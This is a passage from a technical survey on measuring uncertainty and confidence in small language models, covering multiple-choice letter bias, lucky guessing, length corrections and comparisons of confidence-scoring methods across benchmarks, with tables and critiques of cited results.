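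A letter is easier to score than a sentence because every answer has the same length and can be written only one way. However, Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024) point out in *OLMES*, a standard for testing language models, that most models use different tokens for a letter at the start of a line and the same letter after a space. *OLMES* therefore puts a space before each letter in the list, so that its token matches the one the model has to write.

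### Lucky guesses

Suppose a model knows the answers to 40 of 100 questions and guesses the other 60. It gives every guess the same low confidence and is surer of the answers it knows. If the questions are free-form, almost none of the 60 guesses are right. With four options per question, about 15 are right, and with true/false questions, about 30 are.

With four options, the model gets 55 answers right and 45 wrong. The 40 known answers outrank every wrong answer, and the 15 lucky ones tie with every wrong answer, so each counts half. The AUROC is (40 + 7.5)/55, or 0.86. In general, when guesses all have the same low confidence,

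$$\mathrm{AUROC}=1-\tfrac12\times\frac{\text{lucky right answers}}{\text{all right answers}}.$$

| Format | Known | Lucky | Accuracy | AUROC | AURC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free-form | 40 | 0 | 40% | 1.00 | .24 |
| Five options | 40 | 12 | 52% | 0.88 | .19 |
| Four options | 40 | 15 | 55% | 0.86 | .18 |
| True/false | 40 | 30 | 70% | 0.79 | .12 |

The model's knowledge is the same in every row. Accuracy rises with the chance of a lucky guess, and AUROC falls because the confidence score doesn't distinguish lucky guesses from unlucky ones. AURC still improves because fewer answers are wrong. The same method can therefore look worse by AUROC and better by AURC on true/false questions than on free-form ones.

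Guessing lowers AUROC more when a model knows fewer of the answers. If it knows 80 of the 100 answers, AUROC is 0.97 with four options and 0.94 with true/false questions. If it knows only 20, AUROC falls to 0.75 and 0.67. Guessing therefore affects small models more than large ones on the same questions.

Calibration also changes. Suppose the model states a confidence of 1.00 when it has learned the answer and .30 when it guesses. In free-form questions the guesses are never right, so the model is overconfident and its ECE is .18. With four options a quarter of the guesses are right, and ECE falls to .03. With true/false questions half of them are right, so the model is underconfident, with an ECE of .12.

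A model may rule out two of four options and guess between the other two. It is then right half the time, so its confidence should be higher than for a blind guess among all four. The options can also prompt an answer that the model could not have produced without them.

### Preferences for letters and positions

Models tend to favor some answer letters over others. Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, tested 20 models on MMLU, CommonsenseQA and ARC-Challenge, a set of hard school science questions. They gave Llama 30B, an older and larger model, 1,000 MMLU questions, with each letter correct 250 times. It chose A 34.6% of the time and D 15.8%. On the full test, moving every correct answer to A raised its accuracy from 53.1% to 68.2%, and moving them to D lowered it to 41.2%.

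A model might choose A too often because of the letter itself or because A comes first. Zheng and colleagues shuffled the letters so that B, for instance, could label any position, and the imbalance hardly changed. When they removed the letters and had the model choose the option's text, most of the imbalance disappeared. For GPT-3.5 Turbo on MMLU, the standard deviation across letters in how often the model found the right answer fell from 5.5 to 1.0 percentage points. This suggests that the letters are the main cause, though some models still clearly favored certain positions.

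The preferred letter differs between models, even within one family trained on the same data. *SCOPE* (2025), a method for correcting such preferences, reports that Llama models chose the first option most often, whether there were four options or five, while Claude 3 Haiku tended to choose the last of four.

Newer small models still have this problem. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, ran MMLU four times, putting every right answer at A, then at B, then at C, then at D. The table gives the accuracy gap between the best and worst positions, in percentage points.

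| Model | Direct answer | Direct answer after five examples | Step-by-step reasoning | Reasoning after five examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 15.3 | 56.9 | 5.1 | 5.5 |
| Qwen3 8B | 6.6 | 6.2 | 5.0 | 3.7 |
| Qwen3 235B | 12.1 | 10.1 | 2.7 | 1.3 |

The 56.9-point gap appeared when the prompt contained five solved examples. Li and colleagues suspect that the correct answer letters in such examples are unevenly distributed, and a very small model may copy the pattern. The *OLMES* standard avoids this by balancing the letters in its examples.

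Li and colleagues conclude that larger models are much less affected, but their figures only partly support this. When answering directly, Qwen3 235B had a larger gap than Qwen3 8B. Step-by-step reasoning helped more reliably than model size, though less so in other languages, where Qwen3 1.7B still had gaps of 12.8 points in Arabic and about 20 in Chinese, Japanese and Spanish. Those tests used 1,425 questions per position, so chance could explain a gap of 2 or 3 points but not one of 20.

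If a question set spreads the right answers evenly over the letters, much of the preference averages out of the accuracy figure. It does not average out of the confidence scores. Zheng and colleagues model the probability of a letter as the product of a preference for the letter and a belief about the option's content:

$$P(\ell_k\mid x)\;\propto\;P_{\text{letter}}(\ell_k)\times P_{\text{content}}(o_k).$$

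Suppose that, based on content alone, a model gives the right option a probability of .70 and each of the other three .10, and that its preferences for the letters A, B, C and D are .4, .3, .2 and .1. If the right option is at A, the model's confidence in it is .28/.34, or .82. If it is at D, the confidence is .07/.16, or .44. The model picks the right option both times, with the same underlying probabilities, but a threshold of .50 would accept the first answer and reject the second. Across a question set, this noise mixes right and wrong answers in the confidence ranking and makes the ranking worse.

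One remedy is to ask each question several times, rotating the options so that each one gets every letter once, and average the probabilities. In the example, this gives a confidence of .66 wherever the right option started. It multiplies the computation by the number of options, which is a lot for a phone. Zheng and colleagues propose estimating the letter preferences from rotations of about 5% of the questions, then dividing them out of the probabilities for the rest. A developer could estimate the preferences once and store them. The division would recover exactly .70 here, but it relies on the preferences being similar across questions.

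A model's preference for certain letters can also distort its stated confidence if it picks that confidence from a list. *UBENCH* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) shows the model an answer and asks it to choose a range for the probability that the answer is correct, from A for 0–10% to J for 90–100%. The method avoids unreadable replies and did well on calibration. For Llama 3 8B on one reading set, ECE was .075, compared with about .20 for the best alternative, though each of the three runs used only 100 questions. But the order of the ranges is fixed, so a model that favours the letter A will appear unsure and one that favours J will appear certain.

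### What the wrong options do to confidence

Letter confidence compares the listed options with each other. It is high when one option looks much better than the rest, either because the model can answer the question or because the other options are obviously wrong. In the CommonsenseQA question about filling a cup on a river, "waterfall" competes with "bridge" and "valley", which are also found on rivers. If the alternatives were "Tuesday" and "seven", the model would give "waterfall" almost all the probability without having to understand the question. If the list contained no right answer, the normalised probabilities would still add up to 1, so a wrong option could get high confidence.

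*Mind the Confidence Gap* (Chhikara, 2025) measured the effect of adding answer options to SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. Models answered the questions first in free form, then by choosing from the right answer and three wrong ones in random order. GPT-4o mini wrote the wrong options, which had to be plausible and of the same kind as the right answer, such as dates for a question about a date.

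| Model | Accuracy, free-form | Accuracy, options | ECE, free-form | ECE, options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 4.8% | 44.0% | .810 | .361 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.6% | 44.6% | .799 | .367 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 5.5% | 45.6% | .799 | .367 |
| GPT-4o | 35.1% | 73.4% | .450 | .037 |

Giving the small models answer options cut their calibration error by more than half, but this doesn't mean they got better at estimating whether their answers were right. If Llama 3 8B was overconfident throughout, its average confidence was about .86 without options (accuracy of .05 plus an error of .81) and .80 with them. In that case, the error shrank mainly because accuracy rose while confidence barely changed.

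Luck explains only part of the rise in accuracy. A model that knew 5% of the answers and guessed blindly among four options would get about 29% right, not 44%. The options must have helped the models recognise some answers, or some wrong options were easy to rule out. In the lucky-guess example, a model with 44% accuracy would know about 25% of the answers, so the format can change how much a model appears to know as well as how often it guesses correctly.

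Plausible wrong options can also mislead a model. Measured by the share of right answers that became wrong when the options appeared, they misled the small models much more often than GPT-4o. In Chhikara's results, Llama 3 8B gave about 207 right answers in free form, and 62 of them (30%) became wrong. The figures for the other two small models are 28% and 29%. GPT-4o lost 137 of about 1,520 (9%). Chhikara nevertheless reports that larger models are more prone to this, because among the answers that changed between right and wrong, 8.0% got worse for GPT-4o and only 4.4% for Llama 3 8B. That calculation favours the small models, which had far more wrong answers to improve.

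### Letters or whole options

To answer with a letter, a model has to judge the options and match its choice to the right letter. Very small or lightly trained models may not have learned the second step. If they haven't, their letter probabilities mostly reflect a preference for certain letters, so confidence scores based on them aren't much use.

Another method leaves the list out of the prompt and scores each option's text as a continuation of the question. If the question is what the Earth's core is mainly made of, the program puts "basalt", "iron", "magma" and "quartz" after "Answer:" in turn and compares the probabilities the model gives them. The model doesn't have to match answers to letters, but the options never appear together in its prompt. The method also can't properly handle an option such as "none of the above".

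Gu and colleagues compared the two formats on 15 models with 1 to 70 billion parameters and no instruction tuning. On ARC-Challenge, the eight weakest models were close to chance with letters but above it when the program scored whole options. Stronger models did much better with letters. Llama 3 70B scored 93.7% with letters and 69.0% with whole options.

Training seems to matter more than size. The 1.6-billion-parameter StableLM 2 did better with letters on five of ten question sets, while Falcon 7B and MPT 7B did so on none. Gu and colleagues also followed OLMo-7B-0424 through its training. Its letter answers on MMLU stayed at chance until it had processed about 400 billion tokens, although scoring whole options had already shown that it had learned something.

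These models date from 2024 or earlier. Current small models with instruction tuning can generally answer with letters, although the 57-point gap for Qwen3 1.7B shows that this ability can still be fragile. Gu and colleagues recommend testing every model in both formats and keeping the better score. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), the report on a later model family, follows this rule but uses only letters for MMLU because all the models it compares score much higher with them. The rule is sensible for accuracy but creates a problem for confidence, because one model's AUROC might come from letters and another's from whole options.

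Scoring whole options brings back the problem of length, since a long option has a lower probability than a short one. For an option $a$ and a question $q$, researchers use several scores:

| Correction | Score |
|---|---|
| None | $\ln P(a\mid q)$ |
| Per token | $\ln P(a\mid q)$ divided by the number of tokens |
| Per character | $\ln P(a\mid q)$ divided by the number of characters |
| Compared with no question | $\ln P(a\mid q)-\ln P(a\mid \text{“Answer:”})$ |

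The last correction measures how much the question raises the probability of the option. It helps when the right answer is an unusual phrase, such as "whirlpool bath" instead of "bathtub". Gu and colleagues use it for CommonsenseQA and OpenBookQA, and use the per-character correction for HellaSwag, PIQA, Social IQa and MMLU. They based these choices largely on accuracy, and the correction that gives the best accuracy may not give the best confidence scores.

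*When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (Phalod, 2026) shows how much the correction can affect confidence. Phalod listed the options in the prompt but scored their full text, then converted the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. The table compares the AUROC of the chosen option's probability when he averaged its token log-probabilities and when he summed them.

| Model | ARC-Challenge, average | ARC-Challenge, sum | TruthfulQA, average | TruthfulQA, sum |
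|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.555 | 0.753 | 0.593 | 0.742 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.557 | 0.693 | 0.611 | 0.634 |
| Phi-2 | 0.547 | 0.693 | 0.590 | 0.659 |
| TinyLlama 1.1B | 0.484 | 0.537 | 0.562 | 0.503 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 8B | 0.511 | 0.533 | 0.614 | 0.578 |

For Qwen2.5 7B on ARC-Challenge, the sum is a useful signal and the average is barely better than chance. With an error limit of 10%, the sum would let the model answer 33% of the questions and the average less than 1%. The two rules sometimes choose different answers, so the comparison isn't perfectly matched, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

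A likely reason is that averaging brings the options' probabilities closer together, especially when the options are long. Suppose two options have total log-probabilities of −2 and −6. The sum gives the more probable one a confidence of .98. If each option has four tokens, the averages are −0.5 and −1.5, and the confidence drops to .73. With eight tokens each, it drops to .62. The score then depends partly on the length of the options, which has little to do with whether the answer is right. However, the last two rows of the table show that the sum isn't always better, and both models were close to chance accuracy on ARC-Challenge.

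### How much the prompt still matters

Kim and Kang repeated part of their experiment with multiple-choice questions. Their five small models answered SciQ and the four MMLU subjects by choosing one of four letters, with accuracy between 64.6% and 96.4%. Kim and Kang again kept the answers and stated confidence fixed and measured token probability after two prompts. One prompt asked only for a letter, and the other also asked for the probability that the letter was right. The table shows how much the gap between stated confidence and token probability changed with the prompt.

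| Model | ECE, SciQ | ECE, MMLU | AUROC, SciQ | AUROC, MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | .002 | .046 | .007 | .021 |
| Mistral 7B | .020 | .057 | .019 | .000 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | .010 | .031 | .005 | .026 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | .343 | .148 | .173 | .122 |
| Ministral 3 8B | .038 | .012 | .049 | .004 |

The averages are .071 for ECE and .043 for AUROC. The same method had the better AUROC with both prompts in all ten combinations of model and question set, while the method with the better ECE clearly changed between prompts in one combination.

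The fairer free-form comparison starts from the prompt that asks only for a short guess, because both multiple-choice prompts also tell the model what form its answer should take. From that prompt, the free-form changes were .113 for ECE and .050 for AUROC, so the options reduced the prompt's effect on calibration somewhat and made little difference to its effect on ranking. Starting from a bare question gives larger free-form changes of .287 and .189, which make the options seem to reduce token probability's sensitivity to the prompt far more. Even the fairer comparison isn't exact, because the free-form averages also include TriviaQA and TruthfulQA.

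Qwen3.5 9B is a clear exception. It got only about 36 of the 1,000 SciQ questions wrong, so its AUROC there is noisy, but the change on MMLU was large too. A developer can't assume that a letter's probability is stable just because it was stable in four other models.

### Adding "I don't know"

Second Guess, a method by Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal, has a model abstain if adding "I don't know" to the options changes its answer. They tested it with Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B, Granite 3.3 2B and Qwen3 4B on 100 questions each from CommonsenseQA, MMLU-Pro, QASC (science questions that require combining facts) and SuperGPQA (graduate-level questions). They reduced all questions to four options.

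In the pooled results for the 16 combinations of model and question set, the method lowered composite risk (wrong answers given plus right ones withheld) from 40.25% to 29.44%.

| Second reply | Right at first | Wrong at first |
|---|---|---|
| Same answer | 807 | 322 |
| Another of the original options | 138 | 301 |
| "I don't know" | 11 | 21 |
| Total | 956 | 644 |

The models chose "I don't know" for only 32 of 1,600 questions, and nearly all the benefit came from switches between ordinary options. The method withheld half of the wrong answers and 16% of the right ones. If the method is treated as a two-value confidence score, high when the answer stays the same and low when it changes, its AUROC is about 0.67 across all answers combined.

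Second Guess may not need the "I don't know" option. Inserting it at a random place moves some of the other options to new letters, and that alone can change a small model's answer. None of the study's baselines reshuffles the original options without adding a new one. If reshuffling worked as well, Second Guess would be a low-compute consistency test that exploits a small model's preference for certain letters.

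Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal find that the method helps most where the model does worst. On SuperGPQA, Llama's composite risk fell from 68% to 42%, while on CommonsenseQA, Qwen's stayed at 14%. Much of this follows from how composite risk is calculated. If the method withholds half of all wrong answers and 16% of right ones, it lowers composite risk only when the model gets more than about 24% of the questions wrong. With 100 questions per combination, individual results have a margin of error of up to about 10 percentage points.

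One baseline abstains when the probabilities of the possible next tokens are unusually spread out (high entropy). With the original prompt, its composite risk was 36.56%, clearly worse than Second Guess. But at the threshold used, it abstained on only about 13% of questions, compared with 29% for Second Guess. It withheld 1.8 wrong answers for every right one, not far below the 2.2 for Second Guess. A fairer test would set the threshold so that both methods abstain equally often.

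The results also contain an apparent error. For self-evaluation, in which the model checks its own answer and the system abstains if the model rejects it, the table gives an error rate and a composite risk of 32.56% each. These can be equal only if the method withheld no right answers, but the detailed results show that it did. Llama answered 80 CommonsenseQA questions correctly at first, and only 58 right answers remained after self-evaluation. Counting the missing right answers in all 16 combinations raises composite risk to about 38%. Self-evaluation would then be barely better than answering every question, instead of the strongest baseline, and Second Guess would lead it by more than reported.

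### True/false questions

Luck affects scores most when a question has only two possible answers, and a model's preference for one answer also matters more. In Gu and colleagues' tests on a sample of 1,000 BoolQ questions, Pythia 1B scored 56.8%, OLMo 1B 51.3% and TinyLlama 1.1B 63.6%. Always answering "yes" would score about 62%, and none of the three did much better. Llama 3 8B scored 87.5%, so it was clearly using the passages.

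Dividing each answer's log-probability by its number of characters can tilt a model towards "yes". Gu and colleagues noticed that this slightly improved some models' scores on BoolQ, and attribute the gain to "yes" being one character longer than "no". If a model gives "yes" a probability of .46 and "no" .54, dividing by four and three characters (counting the space before each word) gives scores of −.194 and −.205, so the model picks "yes". Since most of the right answers are "yes", this can raise accuracy without the model understanding the questions any better. Gu and colleagues therefore don't adjust the probabilities for length.

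A preference for "yes" also changes AUROC. For example, the earlier model that knows 40% of the answers could be tested on questions where "yes" is the right answer 62% of the time, both among those it knows and among those it guesses.

| How it guesses | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Always "yes" | 77% | 0.76 |
| At random | 70% | 0.79 |
| Always "no" | 63% | 0.82 |

The most accurate version has the lowest AUROC, because more of its right answers are lucky.

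If a model's confidence depends on whether it answers "yes" or "no", this can instead inflate AUROC. For example, a model could ignore the question, answer at random, and always be more confident when it says "yes". If its "yes" answers are right 62% of the time and its "no" answers 38%, its confidence score has an AUROC of 0.62. Calculating AUROC separately for the "yes" and "no" answers would expose this, since both values would be 0.5. A modest AUROC on BoolQ is therefore weak evidence that a method detects doubt about the passage.

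On true/false questions, the model chooses the more probable of two answers whose probabilities add up to 1, so its normalised confidence in that answer can't be below .50. The same holds for PIQA and WinoGrande, which also have two options per question. A rule such as "abstain below .50" would never apply. The .50 minimum also limits how far average confidence can be from accuracy. If a model gets 75% of the questions right, its average confidence lies between .50 and 1, so the difference is at most .25. At the same accuracy on free-form questions, the difference could be as large as .75. A lower ECE on true/false questions may reflect this narrower range.

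The .50 floor on confidence disappears if a researcher uses the raw probability. When "yes" has a probability of .40, "no" .10 and all other tokens .50, the raw confidence is .40 and the normalised confidence is .80. Some of the other tokens may be "Yes" or "YES", which mean the same thing as "yes". For p(True), Phalod adds up the probabilities of the common spellings of "True" and of "False" before comparing the totals, and the same approach works for "yes" and "no". p(True) has no floor at .50, because the model can reject an answer it has already given.

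Repeated sampling produces few distinct scores when every answer is a single word. Two such answers are either identical or have nothing in common, so their Jaccard similarity is 1 or 0. With the five samples that Chuang and colleagues use, yes/no answers can split only 5–0, 4–1 or 3–2, which gives an average similarity of 1, .68 or .52. Four lettered options allow six values. Many right and wrong answers may therefore get the same score.

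Sampling also adds little to the token probabilities. If the model replies with one word at a temperature of 1, sampling only roughly estimates the probability of "yes", which the software can read exactly after one run. When that probability is .90, five samples all agree 59% of the time, and the question then gets the same perfect agreement score as one with a probability of .99. Semantic entropy has no paraphrases to group here, so a program can calculate it directly from the two probabilities. Sampling is more useful if the software hides the probabilities, or if the model writes out its reasoning first, because different lines of reasoning can then lead to different answers.

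## Which uncertainty methods have worked best on small models?

The uncertainty methods that work well on small models mostly use token probabilities, internal activations or agreement among several sampled answers. No method has been best in every comparison, because the ranking depends on the model, the question set and how the researchers set up the comparison. Having the model state its confidence once, along with its answer, is usually among the weakest methods.

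### Probes and perplexity for routing

Chuang and colleagues cover the widest range of question sets. They test eight models: Llama with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters, Phi-3.5-mini, Danube 3.1 4B, Mistral 7B, Qwen2.5 7B and Granite 3.1 8B. For each model they compare average token probability, perplexity, p(True), stated confidence in one and two steps, consistency measured by word overlap, and two probes, one trained on the same question set and one on the other 13. They show AUROC values only in charts, so readers can see the rough order of the methods but not the exact differences between them.

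Both probes and perplexity ranked answers fairly well across models and subjects, while both forms of stated confidence were consistently weak. p(True) was erratic. For Phi-3.5-mini, it worked well on MultiArith but failed on CommonsenseQA, perhaps because a mistake in two-step arithmetic is easier for a model to detect than a poor choice between "waterfall" and "bridge". MultiArith is also small, so its AUROC is noisy.

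The probe trained on the same question set has an advantage over the other methods because it was trained on graded answers to similar questions. The probe trained on the other 13 sets is a fairer comparison, and it also did well, but some of those sets are very similar to the one tested. For SVAMP, they include GSM8K and MultiArith. The result also may not extend to models that reason at length, since such classifiers did only modestly well on them in Khanmohammadi and colleagues' test.

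Perplexity's lead over average token probability is puzzling. If a model answers a multiple-choice question with a single letter, both scores equal the probability of that letter. Eight of the 14 sets are multiple-choice, so the difference must come from the other six sets or from text the models wrote around the letter.

Chuang and colleagues tested routing by sending the questions with the lowest confidence scores to Llama 3.1 70B or GPT-4o mini and plotting overall accuracy against the share sent. The curves for all methods start and end at the same points, where no question or every question goes to the larger model. Random routing gives a straight line between these points, and a good confidence score lifts the curve above it. Suppose a small model gets 70 of 100 questions right and the larger model gets the same 70 right plus 20 others. Sending 30 questions at random raises accuracy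 to 76% on average. Sending exactly the 30 that the small model got wrong raises it to 90%, as much as sending all 100.

The two probes and perplexity were also the three best methods for routing, while stated confidence did poorly. When GPT-4o mini was the larger model, it graded its own answers to free-form questions. This may overstate its accuracy, but it should affect all the methods in much the same way.

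Small models came close to the larger ones on the questions where they were most confident. On PIQA, Danube 3.1 4B was almost as accurate as GPT-4o mini on the top 20% of questions by confidence (about 370). These questions are probably easy for both models, so the result doesn't show that the small model is as capable in general. Still, routing them to the larger model would barely improve accuracy. With two-step stated confidence, the small models were further behind at every cutoff.

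A developer has to choose a routing threshold before seeing users' questions. Chuang and colleagues simulated this by choosing thresholds on 13 question sets and applying them to the 14th. They sorted the questions from the 13 sets into 30 groups by confidence and took 10% of each group. For perplexity and the probe trained on other sets, the routing curves closely matched those from the new set. They attribute the match to confidence scores depending more on the model and method than on the questions. A developer needs to know whether a threshold meant to send 30% of questions sends about 30%. A plot of accuracy against the share actually sent does not show this, because every threshold gives a point on the same curve.

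### Sequence probability against CoCoA

Hobelsberger and colleagues tested only Llama 3.2 3B but give exact figures. In the table, "five samples" means separate runs, and "consistency" is the average similarity among five answers.

| Question set | Method | Accuracy | Average confidence | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | Stated confidence, one answer | .780 | .904 | .183 | 0.646 |
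| BoolQ | Stated confidence, five samples | .768 | .911 | .168 | 0.636 |
| BoolQ | Sequence probability | .790 | .587 | .203 | 0.673 |
| BoolQ | CoCoA | .790 | .652 | .160 | 0.687 |
| SQuAD 2.0 | Stated confidence, one answer | .868 | .976 | .124 | 0.573 |
| SQuAD 2.0 | Stated confidence, five samples | .848 | .774 | .113 | 0.746 |
| SQuAD 2.0 | Consistency | .832 | .615 | .149 | 0.758 |
| SQuAD 2.0 | Sequence probability | .890 | .780 | .122 | 0.836 |
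| SQuAD 2.0 | CoCoA | .890 | .832 | .062 | 0.844 |
| TriviaQA | Stated confidence, one answer | .501 | .681 | .309 | 0.700 |
| TriviaQA | Stated confidence, five samples | .496 | .715 | .233 | 0.690 |
| TriviaQA | Consistency | .510 | .381 | .134 | 0.793 |
| TriviaQA | Sequence probability | .610 | .652 | .147 | 0.841 |
| TriviaQA | CoCoA | .608 | .687 | .167 | 0.841 |
| GSM8K | Stated confidence, one answer | .651 | .988 | .335 | 0.548 |
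| GSM8K | Stated confidence, five samples | .781 | .470 | .145 | 0.736 |
| GSM8K | Sequence probability | .690 | .646 | .104 | 0.838 |
| GSM8K | CoCoA | .680 | .652 | .081 | 0.786 |

On GSM8K, the model stated an average confidence of 98.8% but got only 65.1% of the questions right, and its stated confidence ranked answers barely better than chance. Combining five samples helped considerably on GSM8K and SQuAD 2.0 but did not improve the ranking on BoolQ or TriviaQA.

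Hobelsberger and colleagues conclude that CoCoA is the most reliable method overall. This is true of calibration, where it beats sequence probability on three of the four sets, though both methods' ECE depends on how the researchers rescaled the raw values. For ranking, sequence probability is at least as good. Its AUROC averages 0.80 over the four sets, against 0.79 for CoCoA, and its clearest lead is on GSM8K. CoCoA's small leads on BoolQ and SQuAD 2.0 could be due to chance, because an AUROC near 0.8 has a margin of error of about 0.04 with 500 answers. CoCoA also needs ten extra samples per question. On a phone, sequence probability is the better choice unless calibration matters more than the extra computation.

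Comparisons with the other methods are less fair because the methods scored different sets of answers. On TriviaQA, answer accuracy was about 0.50 for stated confidence and consistency but 0.61 for sequence probability and CoCoA. Hobelsberger and colleagues computed the last two with LM-Polygraph, a software library for uncertainty methods, so the prompts may have differed. Differences in the answers may therefore explain part of the AUROC gap between stated confidence (0.700) and sequence probability (0.841).

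Some of the calibration figures must also be wrong. ECE can't be smaller than the difference between average confidence and accuracy. For stated confidence with five samples on GSM8K, that difference is .311, but the reported ECE is .145. Consistency on SQuAD 2.0 has the same problem, with a difference of .217 and an ECE of .149. CoCoA's average confidence is 65.219% on both BoolQ and GSM8K, which looks like a copying error. None of this affects AUROC.

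Hobelsberger and colleagues also tried a rule for abstaining that keeps an answer only if its CoCoA confidence is above .80. The counts below follow from the accuracies they report.

| Question set | Accuracy, all answers | Accuracy, kept answers | Right answers kept | Wrong answers kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 79.0% | 90.9% | 149 of 395 | 15 of 105 |
| SQuAD 2.0 | 89.0% | 96.0% | 215 of 276 | 9 of 34 |
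| TriviaQA | 60.8% | 87.1% | 230 of 304 | 34 of 196 |
| GSM8K | 68.0% | 89.2% | 173 of 340 | 21 of 160 |

The rule removes most of the errors but also many right answers. On BoolQ it withholds 246 right answers to avoid 90 wrong ones. Composite risk counts a withheld right answer as much as a wrong answer given. By that measure, the rule helps only on TriviaQA, where it lowers the risk from 39% to 22%. A lower threshold would work better on the other datasets.

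### When agreement among samples does better

Consistency wasn't among the three best methods in Chuang and colleagues' comparison, but it led in the one by Ou and colleagues. One likely reason is that Chuang and colleagues measured agreement by shared words, whereas Ou and colleagues' best methods used an entailment model, which can recognise paraphrases.

The results also depend on the model. The table gives Ou and colleagues' AUROC values for TriviaQA when the models answered without reasoning first. "Consistency" refers to the degree matrix method with an entailment model.

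| Method | Qwen3 1.7B | Qwen3 4B | Llama 3.2 1B | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence probability | 0.676 | 0.847 | 0.618 | 0.597 |
| Perplexity | 0.710 | 0.821 | 0.628 | 0.606 |
| p(True) | 0.650 | 0.858 | 0.523 | 0.487 |
| Stated confidence | 0.577 | 0.731 | 0.604 | 0.518 |
| Consistency | 0.699 | 0.757 | 0.814 | 0.836 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.699 | 0.753 | 0.769 | 0.814 |

For Qwen3 4B, p(True) and sequence probability are the best methods in the table, but they do poorly on the two Llama models, where consistency works far better. A developer who tested methods only on Qwen3 4B would therefore pick a poor one for Llama 3.2 3B.

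Results can differ greatly even for the same model and question set. Sequence probability has an AUROC of 0.597 for Llama 3.2 3B on TriviaQA here, but 0.841 in Hobelsberger and colleagues' test. This gap is much too large to be chance, so it must come from the set-up, such as the prompt, the length of the answers, the grader or the sampling settings. The prompt is a plausible cause, given how strongly it affected token probability in Kim and Kang's test.

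Consistency gained more when the model reasoned before answering. The next table gives AUROC for Qwen3 1.7B. It leaves out direct answers to GSM8K because the model got only about 2% of them right.

| Method | TriviaQA, direct | TriviaQA, with reasoning | GSM8K, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence probability | 0.676 | 0.692 | 0.708 |
| Perplexity | 0.710 | 0.664 | 0.644 |
| p(True) | 0.650 | 0.635 | 0.691 |
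| Stated confidence | 0.577 | 0.573 | 0.575 |
| Consistency | 0.699 | 0.844 | 0.884 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.699 | 0.806 | 0.742 |

This is probably because separate lines of reasoning can lead to different answers. BSDetector, which combines agreement among samples with the model's own assessment of its answer, had the best score on GSM8K, 0.927.

Ou and colleagues also rank the methods overall by averaging seven metrics across the small models. Two consistency methods rank highest, followed by sequence probability. This ranking is less reliable than the AUROC values because two of the seven metrics, AURC and AUARC, carry the same information, so the average counts that information twice.

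The methods also seem to have scored different sets of answers on GSM8K. For Qwen3 4B without reasoning, p(True) and sequence probability had similar AUROC values (0.64 and 0.61) but very different AUARC values (0.38 and 0.06). AUARC depends heavily on accuracy, so the model must have answered many more questions correctly in the runs used for p(True), perhaps because the prompt left room for some reasoning.

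### Getting more from stated confidence

Some software returns only text, which rules out token probabilities and probes. *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) tests 24 methods that need only text, using Qwen3 4B and three larger models. It uses 500 questions each from TriviaQA, CoQA, HotpotQA (whose questions require combining several facts) and the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA. The models normally reasoned before answering.

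One method asks the model for several possible answers at once, with probabilities that add up to 1, including one for "none of the above". A reply might give Paris .62, London .18, Berlin .05 and "none of the above" .15. The model has to compare alternatives instead of rating a single answer. Another method, SteerConf, repeats the question with prompts that range from very cautious to very confident. It multiplies the average stated confidence by two measures of consistency across the prompts, one for the confidence and one for the answer. The table gives AUROC for Qwen3 4B.

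| Method | TriviaQA | HotpotQA | CoQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence, one reply | 0.737 | 0.732 | 0.714 |
| Probabilities for several answers, one reply | 0.747 | 0.797 | 0.751 |
| Stated confidence, five samples | 0.843 | 0.813 | 0.779 |
| Probabilities for several answers, five samples | 0.830 | 0.840 | 0.809 |
| Consistency with an entailment model | 0.837 | 0.780 | 0.778 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.810 | 0.761 | 0.736 |
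| SteerConf | 0.887 | 0.863 | 0.795 |

Stated confidence in a single reply does better here than in most other tests on small models. The model is probably part of the reason, since Ou and colleagues found almost the same value for their Qwen3 4B on TriviaQA (0.731). Single-reply confidence is still the weakest method in the table, and using five samples improves it on all three sets.

Asking for several answers in each reply helps calibration most. On HotpotQA, it lowers ECE from .643 for ordinary stated confidence to .198 with a single reply and .079 with five samples. The single-reply version is attractive for a small device because a slightly longer reply takes much less computation than four more replies. SteerConf ranks answers best, but it also chooses which answer to give. Its accuracy on TriviaQA was 45%, against roughly 48% to 53% for the other methods, so part of its advantage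 could come from scoring different answers.

On the multiple-choice TruthfulQA questions, the best method for Qwen3 4B had the model write an explanation for every option before deciding. This method had an AUROC of 0.855, compared with 0.761 when the model stated its confidence in a single reply and 0.696 for semantic entropy. Methods that make the model compare candidate answers therefore did well in both formats.

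### Do larger models rank their answers better?

Larger models make fewer mistakes, but their confidence scores aren't necessarily better at identifying the mistakes they do make. *Also Smaller Models Can Reasonably Self-Evaluate Their Confidence* (Kapikiran, Decker and Runkler, 2026) compared three small models with GPT-4.1 and gpt-oss-120b, an open model with 120 billion parameters. The questions came from TruthfulQA, MMLU and MedMCQA, a set from medical entrance exams.

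Some of the nine scores tested use token probabilities or p(True). Others have the model sample four answers, pick one from the list, and then judge its choice. The table gives each model's highest AUROC and the accuracy of the answers it was measured on.

| Model | TruthfulQA: accuracy, AUROC | MMLU: accuracy, AUROC | MedMCQA: accuracy, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 65%, 0.708 | 56%, 0.622 | 45%, 0.670 |
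| gpt-oss-120b | 60%, 0.692 | 63%, 0.649 | 41%, 0.743 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 61%, 0.731 | 51%, 0.689 | 30%, 0.693 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 51%, 0.734 | 41%, 0.697 | 21%, 0.696 |
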